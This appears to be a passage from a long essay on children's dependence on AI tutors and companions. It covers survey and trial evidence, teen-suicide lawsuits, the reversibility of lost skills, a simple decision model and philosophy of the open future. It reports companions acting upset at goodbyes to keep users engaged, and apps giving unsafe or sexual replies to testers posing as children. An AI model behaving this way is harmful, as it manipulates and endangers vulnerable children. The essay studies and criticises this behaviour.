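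Other surveys find the same link at younger ages. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of American children aged 9 to 17 found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users were also slightly less happy, rating their lives 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. These figures cover all AI use, including homework and search summaries. Older teenagers use AI more often than nine-year-olds, so if they are also lonelier, age would explain part of the loneliness gap.

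Researchers at the University of Ottawa surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, and uOttawa reports that one in five had used AI for emotional support or personal advice. Those students were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. In its survey of American students, The Jed Foundation (2026) found poorer mental health, more loneliness and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among those who used AI for companionship or when upset. Some of those thoughts may date from before the student ever used a chatbot.

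When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about their feelings or a personal problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. But 14% of children who often felt lonely chose a chatbot, as did 16% of those who rated their happiness at six or below. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do. Any harm or benefit is therefore likely to fall mostly on a minority who were already having a hard time, and an average over all children could easily miss it.

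Boys may be more open to these bonds than girls. Among the American chatbot users Bickham and colleagues surveyed, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as potential friends. In all three countries, more than half of the teenagers who got advice from a chatbot had also asked parents or peers about the same topics.

### Which comes first

None of these surveys can show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children use AI more, and the researchers say so. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest an effect in both directions, with struggling children seeking out AI and the AI possibly making things worse. Something else might cause both the loneliness and the AI use. In the Gallup survey, young people with no trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships. A teenager in that position might well be lonely and spend a lot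 of time with a chatbot.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help, but the best ones are of adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. An effect that depends on the questionnaire is unlikely to be large for most people.

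In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start generally still did. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that companions displace human contact. But the effects were small, and the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the same pattern could appear if people turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends.

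Experiments can show the direction of cause and effect, but those so far have studied adults, mostly over short periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised trial lasting several weeks, in which heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to be lonelier and more reliant on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to chat beyond a small daily minimum, so this finding is also a correlation.

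AI companions can probably relieve an adult's loneliness for a while. No comparable experiment has tested what months of companionship do to a child. Researchers could find out without giving companions to children. They could randomly choose some teenagers who already use one, ask them to stop for a month, and compare them with those who carry on.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by simulating the children. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, they had AI models play children and young adults in 30-day relationships with six other models, and scored each day's conversation for safety. Depending on the model, between 44% and 63% of the relationships had a lower average score on the last day than on the first. Scores that varied at random would also fall about half the time, and a relationship that started with the top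 score could not improve. The simulation is not evidence about real children, but it does suggest a hypothesis worth testing, that a companion can pass a short safety test and still behave badly with a teenager over several weeks.

### The deaths that led to lawsuits

Several families in the United States have sued chatbot companies after a child died by suicide. One 14-year-old boy had formed a deep emotional attachment to an AI companion, according to TechRound. Another boy, 16, had used ChatGPT for months, PhillyVoice reports. Character.AI, which faced some of the lawsuits, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

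The lawsuits allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they did. Suicide usually has several causes. Most teenagers now use chatbots, so some of those who die will have used one even if it had no effect on them. Records of the conversations can show how a chatbot responded to a child in danger, but not whether the child would otherwise have lived.

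A companion that responds dangerously to a child is unsafe whether or not a court finds that it caused harm, and testing its responses is much easier than establishing cause. Firmino tested companion apps by telling them she was a child. Most of the replies raised serious safety concerns, and some apps began explicit sexual conversations straight away. Only one showed strong protections, asking her age and adjusting its replies. She reported this in July 2025, and companies may have changed their products since. Parents cannot count on hearing about such incidents. In Common Sense Media's survey, only a third of the children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult.

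### What a companion might do for a child

AI companions may give some children practice at socializing. In the Common Sense Media survey, 40% of young AI users had rehearsed conversations or social skills with AI, rising to 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. A shy twelve-year-old can try out five ways of asking to join a game without being laughed at. Researchers have not yet shown that this practice carries over to interactions with other children. Oh and colleagues point out that shyness, autism or delayed language can make it hard for a child to join in pretend play, and that a responsive, adaptable partner might help. Some of the Cambridge practitioners thought that talking toys could eventually support language and communication.

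Confiding in a chatbot may also be a first step towards asking a person for help. In a RAND survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) reports that those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having sought such advice. They probably used the chatbot in addition to professional care. But most users told nobody about it, so the chatbot's own response matters a great deal. Among the children who had discussed their feelings with AI in the Common Sense Media survey, only 39% said a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who were often or sometimes lonely.

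Some adults credit a companion with much more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These reports are as hard to verify as the claims in the lawsuits, but they are a reason for companies to be careful when they withdraw a companion from people who rely on it.

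### What parents say

Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15 about the idea of using AI in pretend play. Parents liked that it could take on a character and respond to whatever the child invented, which might let more children enjoy role-play. They worried that the same abilities would weaken a child's imagination, encourage emotional attachment and reduce time with people. They opposed using AI this way without a clear understanding of how it works and how it affects children in the long run. The study was small and the use of AI hypothetical, but no company can yet provide that understanding.

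The parents in the Cambridge study had just watched their children play with a real toy, and some were more enthusiastic. One said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Most thought AI toys could help children communicate, though many worried about what the toy might be recording and about one-sided relationships. The parents Oh and colleagues interviewed also imagined AI that would help them join in the game. For example, a father who feels silly playing pirates might manage it if the AI suggested where the treasure was, and his daughter would still be playing with him.

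## When is a child's dependence on AI a harm, and can it be undone?

Someone who received a cochlear implant as a baby will probably depend on it for life and hear little or nothing when the processor's battery dies, yet few people call that a harm. Most parents would call it a harm if their daughter could not write a paragraph without a chatbot, or panicked whenever her AI companion was offline. The implant user and the girl both depend on a technology, because without it they lose an ability or struggle to cope. The cases differ in how each person would have fared if they had never had the technology, since the girl would probably have learned to write without a chatbot, but the implant user would not have heard without the implant.

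Even a cochlear implant can leave a child harmfully dependent if the family gave up signing, because when the battery runs out the child may have no usable language until it is recharged. Parents therefore have to consider what the child can fall back on.

### Tools, skills and relationships

People often depend on tools for particular tasks. An accountant who adds up columns on a computer would be slow without it, but she can do arithmetic and would notice an absurd total. A dyslexic pupil may rely on an AI to read a history chapter aloud and still learn the history. The main drawback of such dependence is that the tool may fail.

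Dependence is more serious when a tool replaces a skill that would otherwise have formed, as when a pupil has a chatbot write their essays for three years and never learns to organise an argument. Not every such loss matters, and hardly anyone regrets being unable to work out a square root by hand. The loss seems to matter most when later learning builds on the skill, or when people need it to check the tool. For example, a pupil who never learned to estimate won't notice that a chatbot's answer is ten times too big.

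Dependence on a relationship is harder to judge, because children depend on people too and nobody wants them to stop. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, probably written by teenagers. It offers a useful test by focusing more on what companion use pushed aside than on how often someone used one. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Some companions acted upset when a user said goodbye. A grandmother may also be sad when a child leaves, but no company designed her sadness to keep the child talking. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

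The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress and used software to estimate the writers' ages, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are.

### Can a tool be part of a child's mind?

Some philosophers take a much more relaxed view of relying on tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was at that address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. This holds only if he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He must also have written the entry because he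 had accepted it as true, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

On this view, a closed-book exam is like a memory test that Otto has to take without his notebook. The Chinese pupils' exam marks would then have fallen mostly because they were tested without a tool they will have as adults.

The usual objection is that a child has not yet developed the abilities the tool is supposed to extend. Otto could already read, find his way around a city and tell a plausible address from a silly one. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) said of students who use experts' labour-saving tools, "You simply learn dependency." Fan separates using AI to apply an ability one already has from using it while the ability is still forming, and notes that this depends on the person and the subject rather than on age. Adults can be novices too, and software engineers who used AI while learning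 an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. A 15-year-old who grew up speaking Spanish, however, loses little by letting AI draft a letter in Spanish.

A defender of the extended mind can answer that children have always formed their minds around tools. Children who train for years on an abacus, for example, can often calculate quickly by picturing one. This is a good reply to the claim that tools in themselves stunt children. But a child using an abacus carries out every step, which is presumably why the skill survives without it, whereas a pupil who copies a chatbot's answer carries out none. A general chatbot also doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions very well. The company can change it or withdraw it from minors, and it makes mistakes, so trusting it without question is unwise.

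### Fading

Good teachers help a beginner a great deal at first and then less and less, a practice educational psychologists call fading. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described the broader method, scaffolding, in 1976, after watching a tutor help children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid. Under a rule Wood later set out, a tutor should give more specific help when the child fails at a step, and less help next time when the child succeeds.

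A tutor teaching a pupil to add fractions might begin with a complete worked example. The next example leaves out the last step, the one after that leaves out two, and so on until the pupil solves a whole problem alone. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues (2002) found that students taught this way did better on similar problems than students who alternated complete examples with problems to solve.

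Withdrawing help too early also fails. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which students made far fewer revisions when AI feedback only prompted them to reflect than when it told them what to change. Students who got both kinds of feedback revised the most.

General chatbots don't gradually withdraw their help as a pupil improves, because they have no reliable record of what the pupil can do alone and the pupil decides how much help to ask for. In the Chinese county, Strömberg and colleagues found that after six months no AI user still took more than 65 minutes over an assignment, although some pupils without AI did. A company that earns money from use also has little reason to make its product unnecessary. Parents can withdraw the help in a crude way by asking the child to do the last few problems of each exercise without a device.

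Adults can learn from AI help even when it isn't gradually withdrawn. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, and those who had used it wrote better letters the next day without it. They apparently learned from the good examples it showed them. But these adults could already write, and seeing a polished letter probably helps them more than it would help a nine-year-old who is still learning to build a sentence.

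Whether people write unaided before using AI may matter too. In the final session of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment that recorded brain activity during essay writing, 18 participants swapped conditions. According to Education Week (2025), those who had been using ChatGPT and then wrote without it did not reach the brain activity of the group that had never had it, while those who had written unaided showed more brain connectivity once they got it. The researchers suggested introducing AI after writers have first worked on their own. This is sensible advice, but 18 people are too few to establish it.

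### When the supplier changes the terms

Implant users also depend on a company. The part inside the head can last for decades, but the processor outside wears out, and only a compatible one will work. When the Danish firm Oticon Medical left the cochlear implant business, its competitor Cochlear took over in 2024 and promised to support existing users. Another implant, the Argus II, gave some blind people a crude form of vision, but its American maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people had devices the company no longer supported.

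Suppliers of AI companions have already made much larger changes, much faster. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chat to two hours a day and lower that limit further (Fortune, 2025). The company phased out access on a fixed schedule, giving a casual user the same few weeks as someone who had talked to one character every night for a year. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one teenager had been using such an app to manage their mental health and lost access for being a minor. Others favoured limits on sexual content but objected to losing the comfort and creative play as well.

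The company had good safety reasons for acting, but many minors may have stayed anyway. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), signing up with a false age has been easy.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, planning to auction its platform along with users' chats, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition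 the successful bidder, at over $32 million. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. The court must still approve the sale, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

Leaving minors' chats out of the sale protects their privacy, but it also shows how little say they have over a relationship that may have mattered to them. The sale will presumably include the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult.

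A companion can also change while the company stays in business. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and dropped GPT-4o from the standard menu, then restored it for paying users after protests. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user compared an update to an unwanted breakup, and another felt that the character had died. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. An update made it colder, and the user grieved and left for good. Other users copied their old chats to a new account or rebuilt the character on another service, and one found that the copy did not feel like the same companion.

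When an audiologist changes how a hearing implant sounds, the patient is in the room and can ask for the old settings back. Companies that change an AI companion could offer users something similar by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while. Parents can't guarantee that a company will do either, so a child may lose a companion they are attached to when the company's business plans change.

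### Stopping, relearning and lost time

To undo a parent's choice about AI, the child has to stop using the system and then recover any skill that suffered. Even then, some of the time spent on it may be gone for good.

Stopping is physically trivial compared with removing an implant, but it can still be difficult for a child who is attached to a companion. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers describe repeatedly deleting Character.AI and reinstalling it whenever they felt low. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) counts what Reddit users said had helped them. Cutting down or stopping got 13 favourable reports and 15 unfavourable ones, while a substitute such as drawing, gaming or writing stories got 18 favourable reports out of 19. Building real relationships helped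 all four people who had used a chatbot for company and none of the three who had used it for role-play. These are tiny numbers from people who chose to post, but they suggest that a parent who takes a companion away should have something to put in its place.

Recovering a skill is probably easier for someone who once had it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, uses "de-skilling" to mean the decay of an ability through disuse, and argues that resuming practice is, in principle, a simple remedy. De-skilling is also easy to spot, because earlier test results show that the person used to be competent. A child who never learned to write an argument has no earlier result to compare against.

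No published study seems to have taken AI away from children after long use and tracked whether their skills came back. The nearest evidence mostly covers adults and short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Fan adds that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But they were tested immediately after losing the AI, so they may have been annoyed rather than less able. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

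Two experiments that waited longer before testing people reached opposite results. Fan describes one with 120 people, in which unrestricted chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The other is the 211-person experiment on asking AI for explanations or for finished text. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested the undergraduates again after a week and found that part of the gain had lasted. Even the students who had AI write for them had lost only a temporary advantage. A third experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no loss at either education level immediately after people stopped using an assistant, though its follow-up questions were about the task they had just done.

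Some effects of AI help may last after the help ends. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports that people who did creative tasks with ChatGPT lost their gains in creativity once they no longer had it, but their ideas remained unusually alike.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how dependence on AI could become irreversible. It draws partly on data from 19 experienced doctors, whose rate of finding precancerous growths in the bowel fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI, and on the 17% loss among the Turkish maths pupils. It treats both as forgetting, but the pupils had learned less in those lessons rather than forgotten anything, and that needs a different remedy. The data behind the model's forgetting rates also cover declines but not recoveries, so they can't show that any real dependence is permanent.

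The most hopeful sign is that the exam loss in the Chinese county shrank over time. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar improvement when they followed only the pupils who started using AI in October 2022, so the improvement does not come from more careful pupils starting later.

Lost time is harder to make up, even when every skill can still be learned. After the 2005 earthquake in northern Pakistan, schools near the fault line closed for about 14 weeks. Tahir Andrabi, Benjamin Daniels and Jishnu Das found that four years later the children there were roughly a year and a half of schooling behind. They had evidently kept learning less after they returned, perhaps because lessons had moved on without them. Children whose mothers had finished primary school showed no gap, so recovery was possible with help at home. If good one-to-one tutoring recovered a third of a standard deviation a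 year, the Chinese pupils would need about two and a half years to make up their loss in maths, and they would spend time on old maths while their classmates learned something new.

### Start now or wait?

Suppose a parent can either start a child on an AI system now and stop if things go badly, or wait for better evidence and start only if that evidence is favourable. Let p be the chance that the system is good for the child and G the benefit if it is. Waiting loses a share w of that benefit. If the system is bad, it does harm B, and the child recovers from a share r of that harm after stopping.

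Starting now brings the whole benefit with probability p. With probability 1 − p it brings the part of the harm that stopping can't repair. The expected value is therefore

p·G − (1 − p)(1 − r)·B

Waiting brings the reduced benefit with probability p. If the system is bad the parent finds out, never starts, and loses nothing, so the expected value is

p·(1 − w)·G

Subtracting this from the value of starting now leaves p·w·G − (1 − p)(1 − r)·B. Starting now is better when

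p·w·G > (1 − p)(1 − r)·B

The left side is the benefit lost by waiting and the right side is the harm that can't be undone, each multiplied by its probability. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developments that permanently destroy a natural area. A large benefit therefore isn't in itself a reason to hurry. If a child could have nearly all of it next year, w is close to zero and so is the left side.

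The numbers below are illustrative guesses on a scale where a successful early implant is worth 100. The implant row compares surgery in the first year with surgery about three years later and assumes that the family uses sign language in both cases.

| | p | G | w | B | r | p·w·G | (1 − p)(1 − r)·B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early implant | 0.8 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 40 | 9 | Start now |
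| Coaching maths tutor, age 12 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Start now |
| Toddler's companion toy | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | Wait |

Implanting now is clearly better than waiting, even though the implant is the hardest of the three to reverse, because the window for learning speech closes and waiting would lose half the benefit. This result assumes that the parents keep signing. If they stopped after the operation, a failed implant could leave the child without a full language, and B might be 250 instead of 50. The right side would then be 45, and it would be better to wait and keep signing.

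For the tutor, the two sides are close. The hint-giving tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested largely avoided the loss, so p is above a half. A child can still learn algebra later, so w reflects only the courses that build on it. The case for starting rests mainly on r, since a parent who checks regularly can stop before much damage is done.

The toy does badly on almost any plausible numbers. A parent who is 80% sure that it is good for the child still gets 0.4 on the left and 3 on the right. Nobody has shown that talking to a machine gives toddlers anything they couldn't gain later. If the toy replaces conversation with people, the harm would come in the years when children learn to talk.

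The calculation assumes that waiting gives the parent an answer, but a few months' delay usually won't. Nobody will learn much if every family waits for other people's children to go first. The calculation also leaves out the option of trying a system on a small scale. A parent could allow a tutor for one subject for a month and then test the child without it. That reduces B and raises r, and the parent learns about this particular child, which no published trial makes possible.

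### Noticing late and changing a whole school

Late detection can reverse the result for the tutor. An r of 0.8 assumes that somebody notices the problem within a few months. If nobody notices for two years, which is how long the full loss took to appear in the Chinese entrance exams, r might be only 0.5. The right side then rises to 2, above the 1.5 on the left, even if the harm is no larger. With these numbers, starting now is better only if more than about 62% of the harm can be undone.

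School leaders may notice the harm even later than parents. Strömberg and colleagues calculate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the first two school years, because few pupils had started using it. By June 2025 the fall was 9.9%, and many recent users had yet to feel the full effect. An administrator watching the average would have had little reason to act until most pupils were using AI.

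A child who gives up an AI tutor also needs other teaching to go back to. If only one family stops, going back is easy because the school still has textbooks, a teacher who marks essays, and classmates who do the homework themselves. If the school has reorganised around the AI and let its remedial teachers go, families can no longer undo the choice on their own, and r falls for every pupil at once. The school also no longer has pupils taught without the AI, so it has lost the comparison that would reveal a problem. Similarly, as more deaf children received cochlear implants and went to ordinary schools, many schools for the deaf lost pupils, which left fewer places for a child whose implant worked less well than hoped.

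The Chinese county had not reached that point even with about 80% of pupils using AI. Strömberg and colleagues found that non-users did no worse in classes with many users than in classes with few. But those schools still gave ordinary lessons and monthly closed-book exams. A school can keep the change reversible by switching one year group at a time, as the Tennessee schools in effect did for the Khanmigo trial.

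## Can growing up with AI narrow a child's future or change who the child becomes?

A pupil who falls behind in algebra after a year of leaning on a chatbot usually knows it and wants to catch up. But some uses of AI might change what a child wants. A girl who has confided in an AI companion since she was nine may feel at sixteen that she has missed nothing, and then neither she nor anyone else sees anything to undo. Philosophers have long argued about parental choices that shape a child in this way, including which options parents may close off and how far the grown child's own opinion can settle whether the choice was right.

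### Rights held in trust

Feinberg set out the right to an open future in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, which Millum quotes and criticises at length in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights belong only to adults, such as the right to practise a religion of their choosing, and children have special claims to food and care because they depend on other people. Feinberg added "rights-in-trust", which look like adult freedoms but which parents and the state must save for the child until the child can use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to walk there later. The right to an open future is Feinberg's name for the whole set of rights-in-trust.

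He based it on two values, running one's own life and living a fulfilled one. It doesn't mean letting children do as they like, because respecting the adult a child will become often requires "preventing his free choice now". On this view, a father who deletes a companion app from his ten-year-old's phone may be protecting her freedom as an adult.

Feinberg saw a puzzle here. If adults are to be the product of their own choices, somebody must already have existed to do the choosing. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, explains Feinberg's answer that the process is gradual. A baby already has leanings from heredity and its first surroundings, and at each stage the child contributes more to what comes next. Parents should leave room for that contribution. A chatbot that follows a seven-year-old's questions about volcanoes wherever they lead probably leaves more room than a cartoon,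 while one that keeps steering her back to itself leaves less.

In the hard case of *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents, members of a traditional Christian farming community, take their children out of school at 13 or 14, two years earlier than the state required. Feinberg wrote that "an education that renders a child fit for only one way of life" permanently closes off the others. But he did not call the ruling mistaken, because he thought the two years made little difference to the child and might decide whether the sect survived. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent, because a pupil who leaves at 14 may never go back. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom from interference.

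### Parents who wanted a deaf child

Dena Davis, an American bioethicist, applied Feinberg's idea to parents with a disability who asked genetic counsellors to help them have a child who shared it. Counsellors learn not to steer their clients, but these requests deeply troubled most of them. In *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Davis (1997) argued that counsellors should see a conflict between the parents' autonomy and the child's future autonomy, rather than between the parents' wishes and the child's welfare. A counsellor could then object without claiming, for example, that deaf people have bad lives.

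Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, gives the example of a deaf couple who want a deaf baby, so the mother deliberately catches an infection that causes deafness in the womb. Baby Ann could have been born hearing or deaf, so if deafness is the less desirable condition, her parents have harmed her. In a real case that caused an outcry in 2002, Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a Deaf American couple, chose a sperm donor with a family history of deafness. With another donor they would have had a different child, so it is hard to say whom they harmed. A choice about AI is like Baby Ann's case, because the same child could grow up with or without an AI companion.

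Others, such as Hladek (2002) in *Cochlear implants, the deaf culture, and ethics*, have used the principle to defend implant surgery for babies born deaf because it offers them an open future. Sparrow, writing about Duchesneau and McCullough, asks whether parents owe a child the best possible life or the widest possible set of opportunities. He thinks seeing how parents could owe both helps explain why a Deaf couple might want a Deaf child.

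Davis objects much less strongly to parents shaping a child's beliefs than to their shaping a child's body. Someone raised as a secular Jew can become a Roman Catholic, even if the change is never quite complete, but someone born deaf cannot decide at 20 to have been born hearing. Values that a child picks up from an AI are closer to a religious upbringing than to deafness, so the objection to them is weaker. Schooling lies somewhere between the two. Davis criticised the *Yoder* ruling because a child who misses the two years of school at issue may never make them up.

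### How open does a future have to be?

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Mills doubted that keeping a child's future open is either possible or desirable. Keeping all of it open isn't possible. A boy who spends his Saturdays swimming can't spend them on the violin, and every child grows up with some first language and not another. The political theorist William Galston similarly objected that families can't help shaping children in particular ways. Feinberg would have agreed, and he expected parents to pass on their own values. Murdoch therefore thinks Galston misread him.

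A deeper doubt is whether keeping a child's options open is desirable. A child sent to eight after-school clubs may not get past the beginner stage in any of them. Most concert violinists started very young, and someone who grew up inside a religion knows it in a way that an adult convert seldom does. Adults have these options only if someone limited their other options early. Amish life is itself an option that an ordinary American childhood doesn't offer, so a neutral observer can't simply count which upbringing leaves more options.

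Much therefore depends on how demanding the right is. Millum distinguishes three readings. The strong one requires parents to preserve everything an adult might permissibly choose, the moderate one requires a reasonable range, and the weak one protects only the capacities a person needs to choose at all. Feinberg's wording supports more than one of these. He wanted education to leave a child "as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere objected only to closing "certain key options".

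The strong reading has absurd results. Millum imagines two parents. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter in a sect that accepts only people baptised as infants. Shamina takes a good job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Each parent has permanently closed an option or made it much harder to take up, but hardly anyone would say that either has violated their child's rights.

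Millum also rejects the argument that seems to lie behind the strong reading, which is that nobody may make certain choices for a child now because the child will become an adult entitled to make them. On Millum's view, respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A baby hasn't decided anything yet, so there is no decision to respect.

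The moderate reading is easier to accept. In a 2006 article on Feinberg and Mills, Mianna Lotz defended a version of it in which parents owe a child a range of feasible and worthwhile options, along with the skills to reflect on them critically. Someone still has to judge which options are worthwhile, and the phrase "open future" gives no criterion for that. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, concludes that no such distinct right exists, and that any sound claims made about it follow from children's interests or from other rights.

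He is probably right that the phrase settles few arguments. But he set the weak reading aside in his earlier article because almost nobody disputes that children should become able to choose, and with AI, people worry partly about that ability. A child loses little if a tutor crowds out oboe lessons, but an 18-year-old who has never had to weigh two arguments or put up with a friend's bad mood lacks skills used in nearly every later choice.

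### A struggling reader and a lonely twelve-year-old

Suppose a 13-year-old boy reads at the level of an eight-year-old. He can follow history and science well when somebody reads to him, but nobody has the time, so he is failing both and will probably leave school as soon as the law allows. Then an AI tutor reads the chapters aloud, answers his questions and turns his dictated answers into text. He passes both subjects and stays in school. That gives him more options later, and he may also stop thinking of himself as stupid.

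The danger is that his reading lessons stop once his marks recover. He would then reach 18 with a school certificate but unable to read a tenancy agreement without a company's AI product. On any of Millum's readings, the remedy is to add the technology and keep teaching what it might replace, as with a deaf child who has an implant. None of the trials of AI tutors lasted long enough to show whether such a boy would stay in school, so that benefit is only a reasonable hope.

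The companion is a harder case because it affects what the child wants. Suppose a lonely girl of 12 talks to one every night for four years. It is always available, it remembers everything she tells it, and the conversation is always about her. She comes to think that this is what a friend is like, and the girls at school seem selfish by comparison. Every option she had is still formally open, but she is less likely to want some of them. Vosloo and Aptel suggest that a flattering chatbot might nudge a shy child into staying indoors with it, but they present this as a possibility, not a measured effect.

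Feinberg's right doesn't fit this case well. Millum points out that rights-in-trust are meant to be adult freedoms held over for the child, and no adult has a right that other people not influence their tastes. But adults can object to how others influence them. A car dealer who explains how a model fits a customer's needs does nothing wrong, while one who uses hidden techniques to trigger an automatic response arguably does. Parents could judge a companion the same way. One that tells the girl that most friendships include quarrels influences her fairly, but one that acts hurt whenever she says goodnight, as some do, manipulates her, whatever she ends up preferring. An older child already has some judgment of her own, and Millum thinks that is a moral reason not to manipulate her now, apart from any effect on her future.

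### Preferences that the choice creates

Parents cannot always settle these cases by asking what the child would want. The best-known explanation of why is in the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as tasting a fruit for the first time does. Some also change what a person cares about. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative, and the main example is having a first child.

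The usual advice about a big decision is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be and allow for how likely it is. Paul argues that a person facing a transformative experience can't judge how good an outcome would be, because they don't know what it will be like for them and their values will have changed by the time they live with it. Paul suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to find out who one will become. That may suit an adult who is thinking about parenthood, but it is much less attractive when a parent is choosing for a child, because the child is the one who will be changed.

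*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines that situation, using cochlear implants as its main example. Parents who choose an implant help decide what sort of person their child can become. The child's interests and values aren't yet fixed and will depend partly on the decision, so parents can't settle it by consulting the child's future preferences. Suppose a girl who grows up with an AI companion would prefer that life to one spent among difficult friends, but would prefer the life among friends if she were raised without the companion. A parent who promises to follow her preferences still has to choose which set to follow.

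### Being glad afterwards

Parents often justify a decision by saying that the child will thank them one day. Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, examined this reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). The reasoning works well for small decisions. If Harman stays in to write a paper instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow, so she should stay in.

Then she imagines parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, who are considering an implant. They have deaf friends who value their lives and wouldn't wish to have been different. If they refuse the implant, Stevie will probably grow up happy and shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they refused. So they refuse. But they would have been just as glad if they had chosen the implant. The same reasoning supports both decisions, so it must be mistaken in at least one case.

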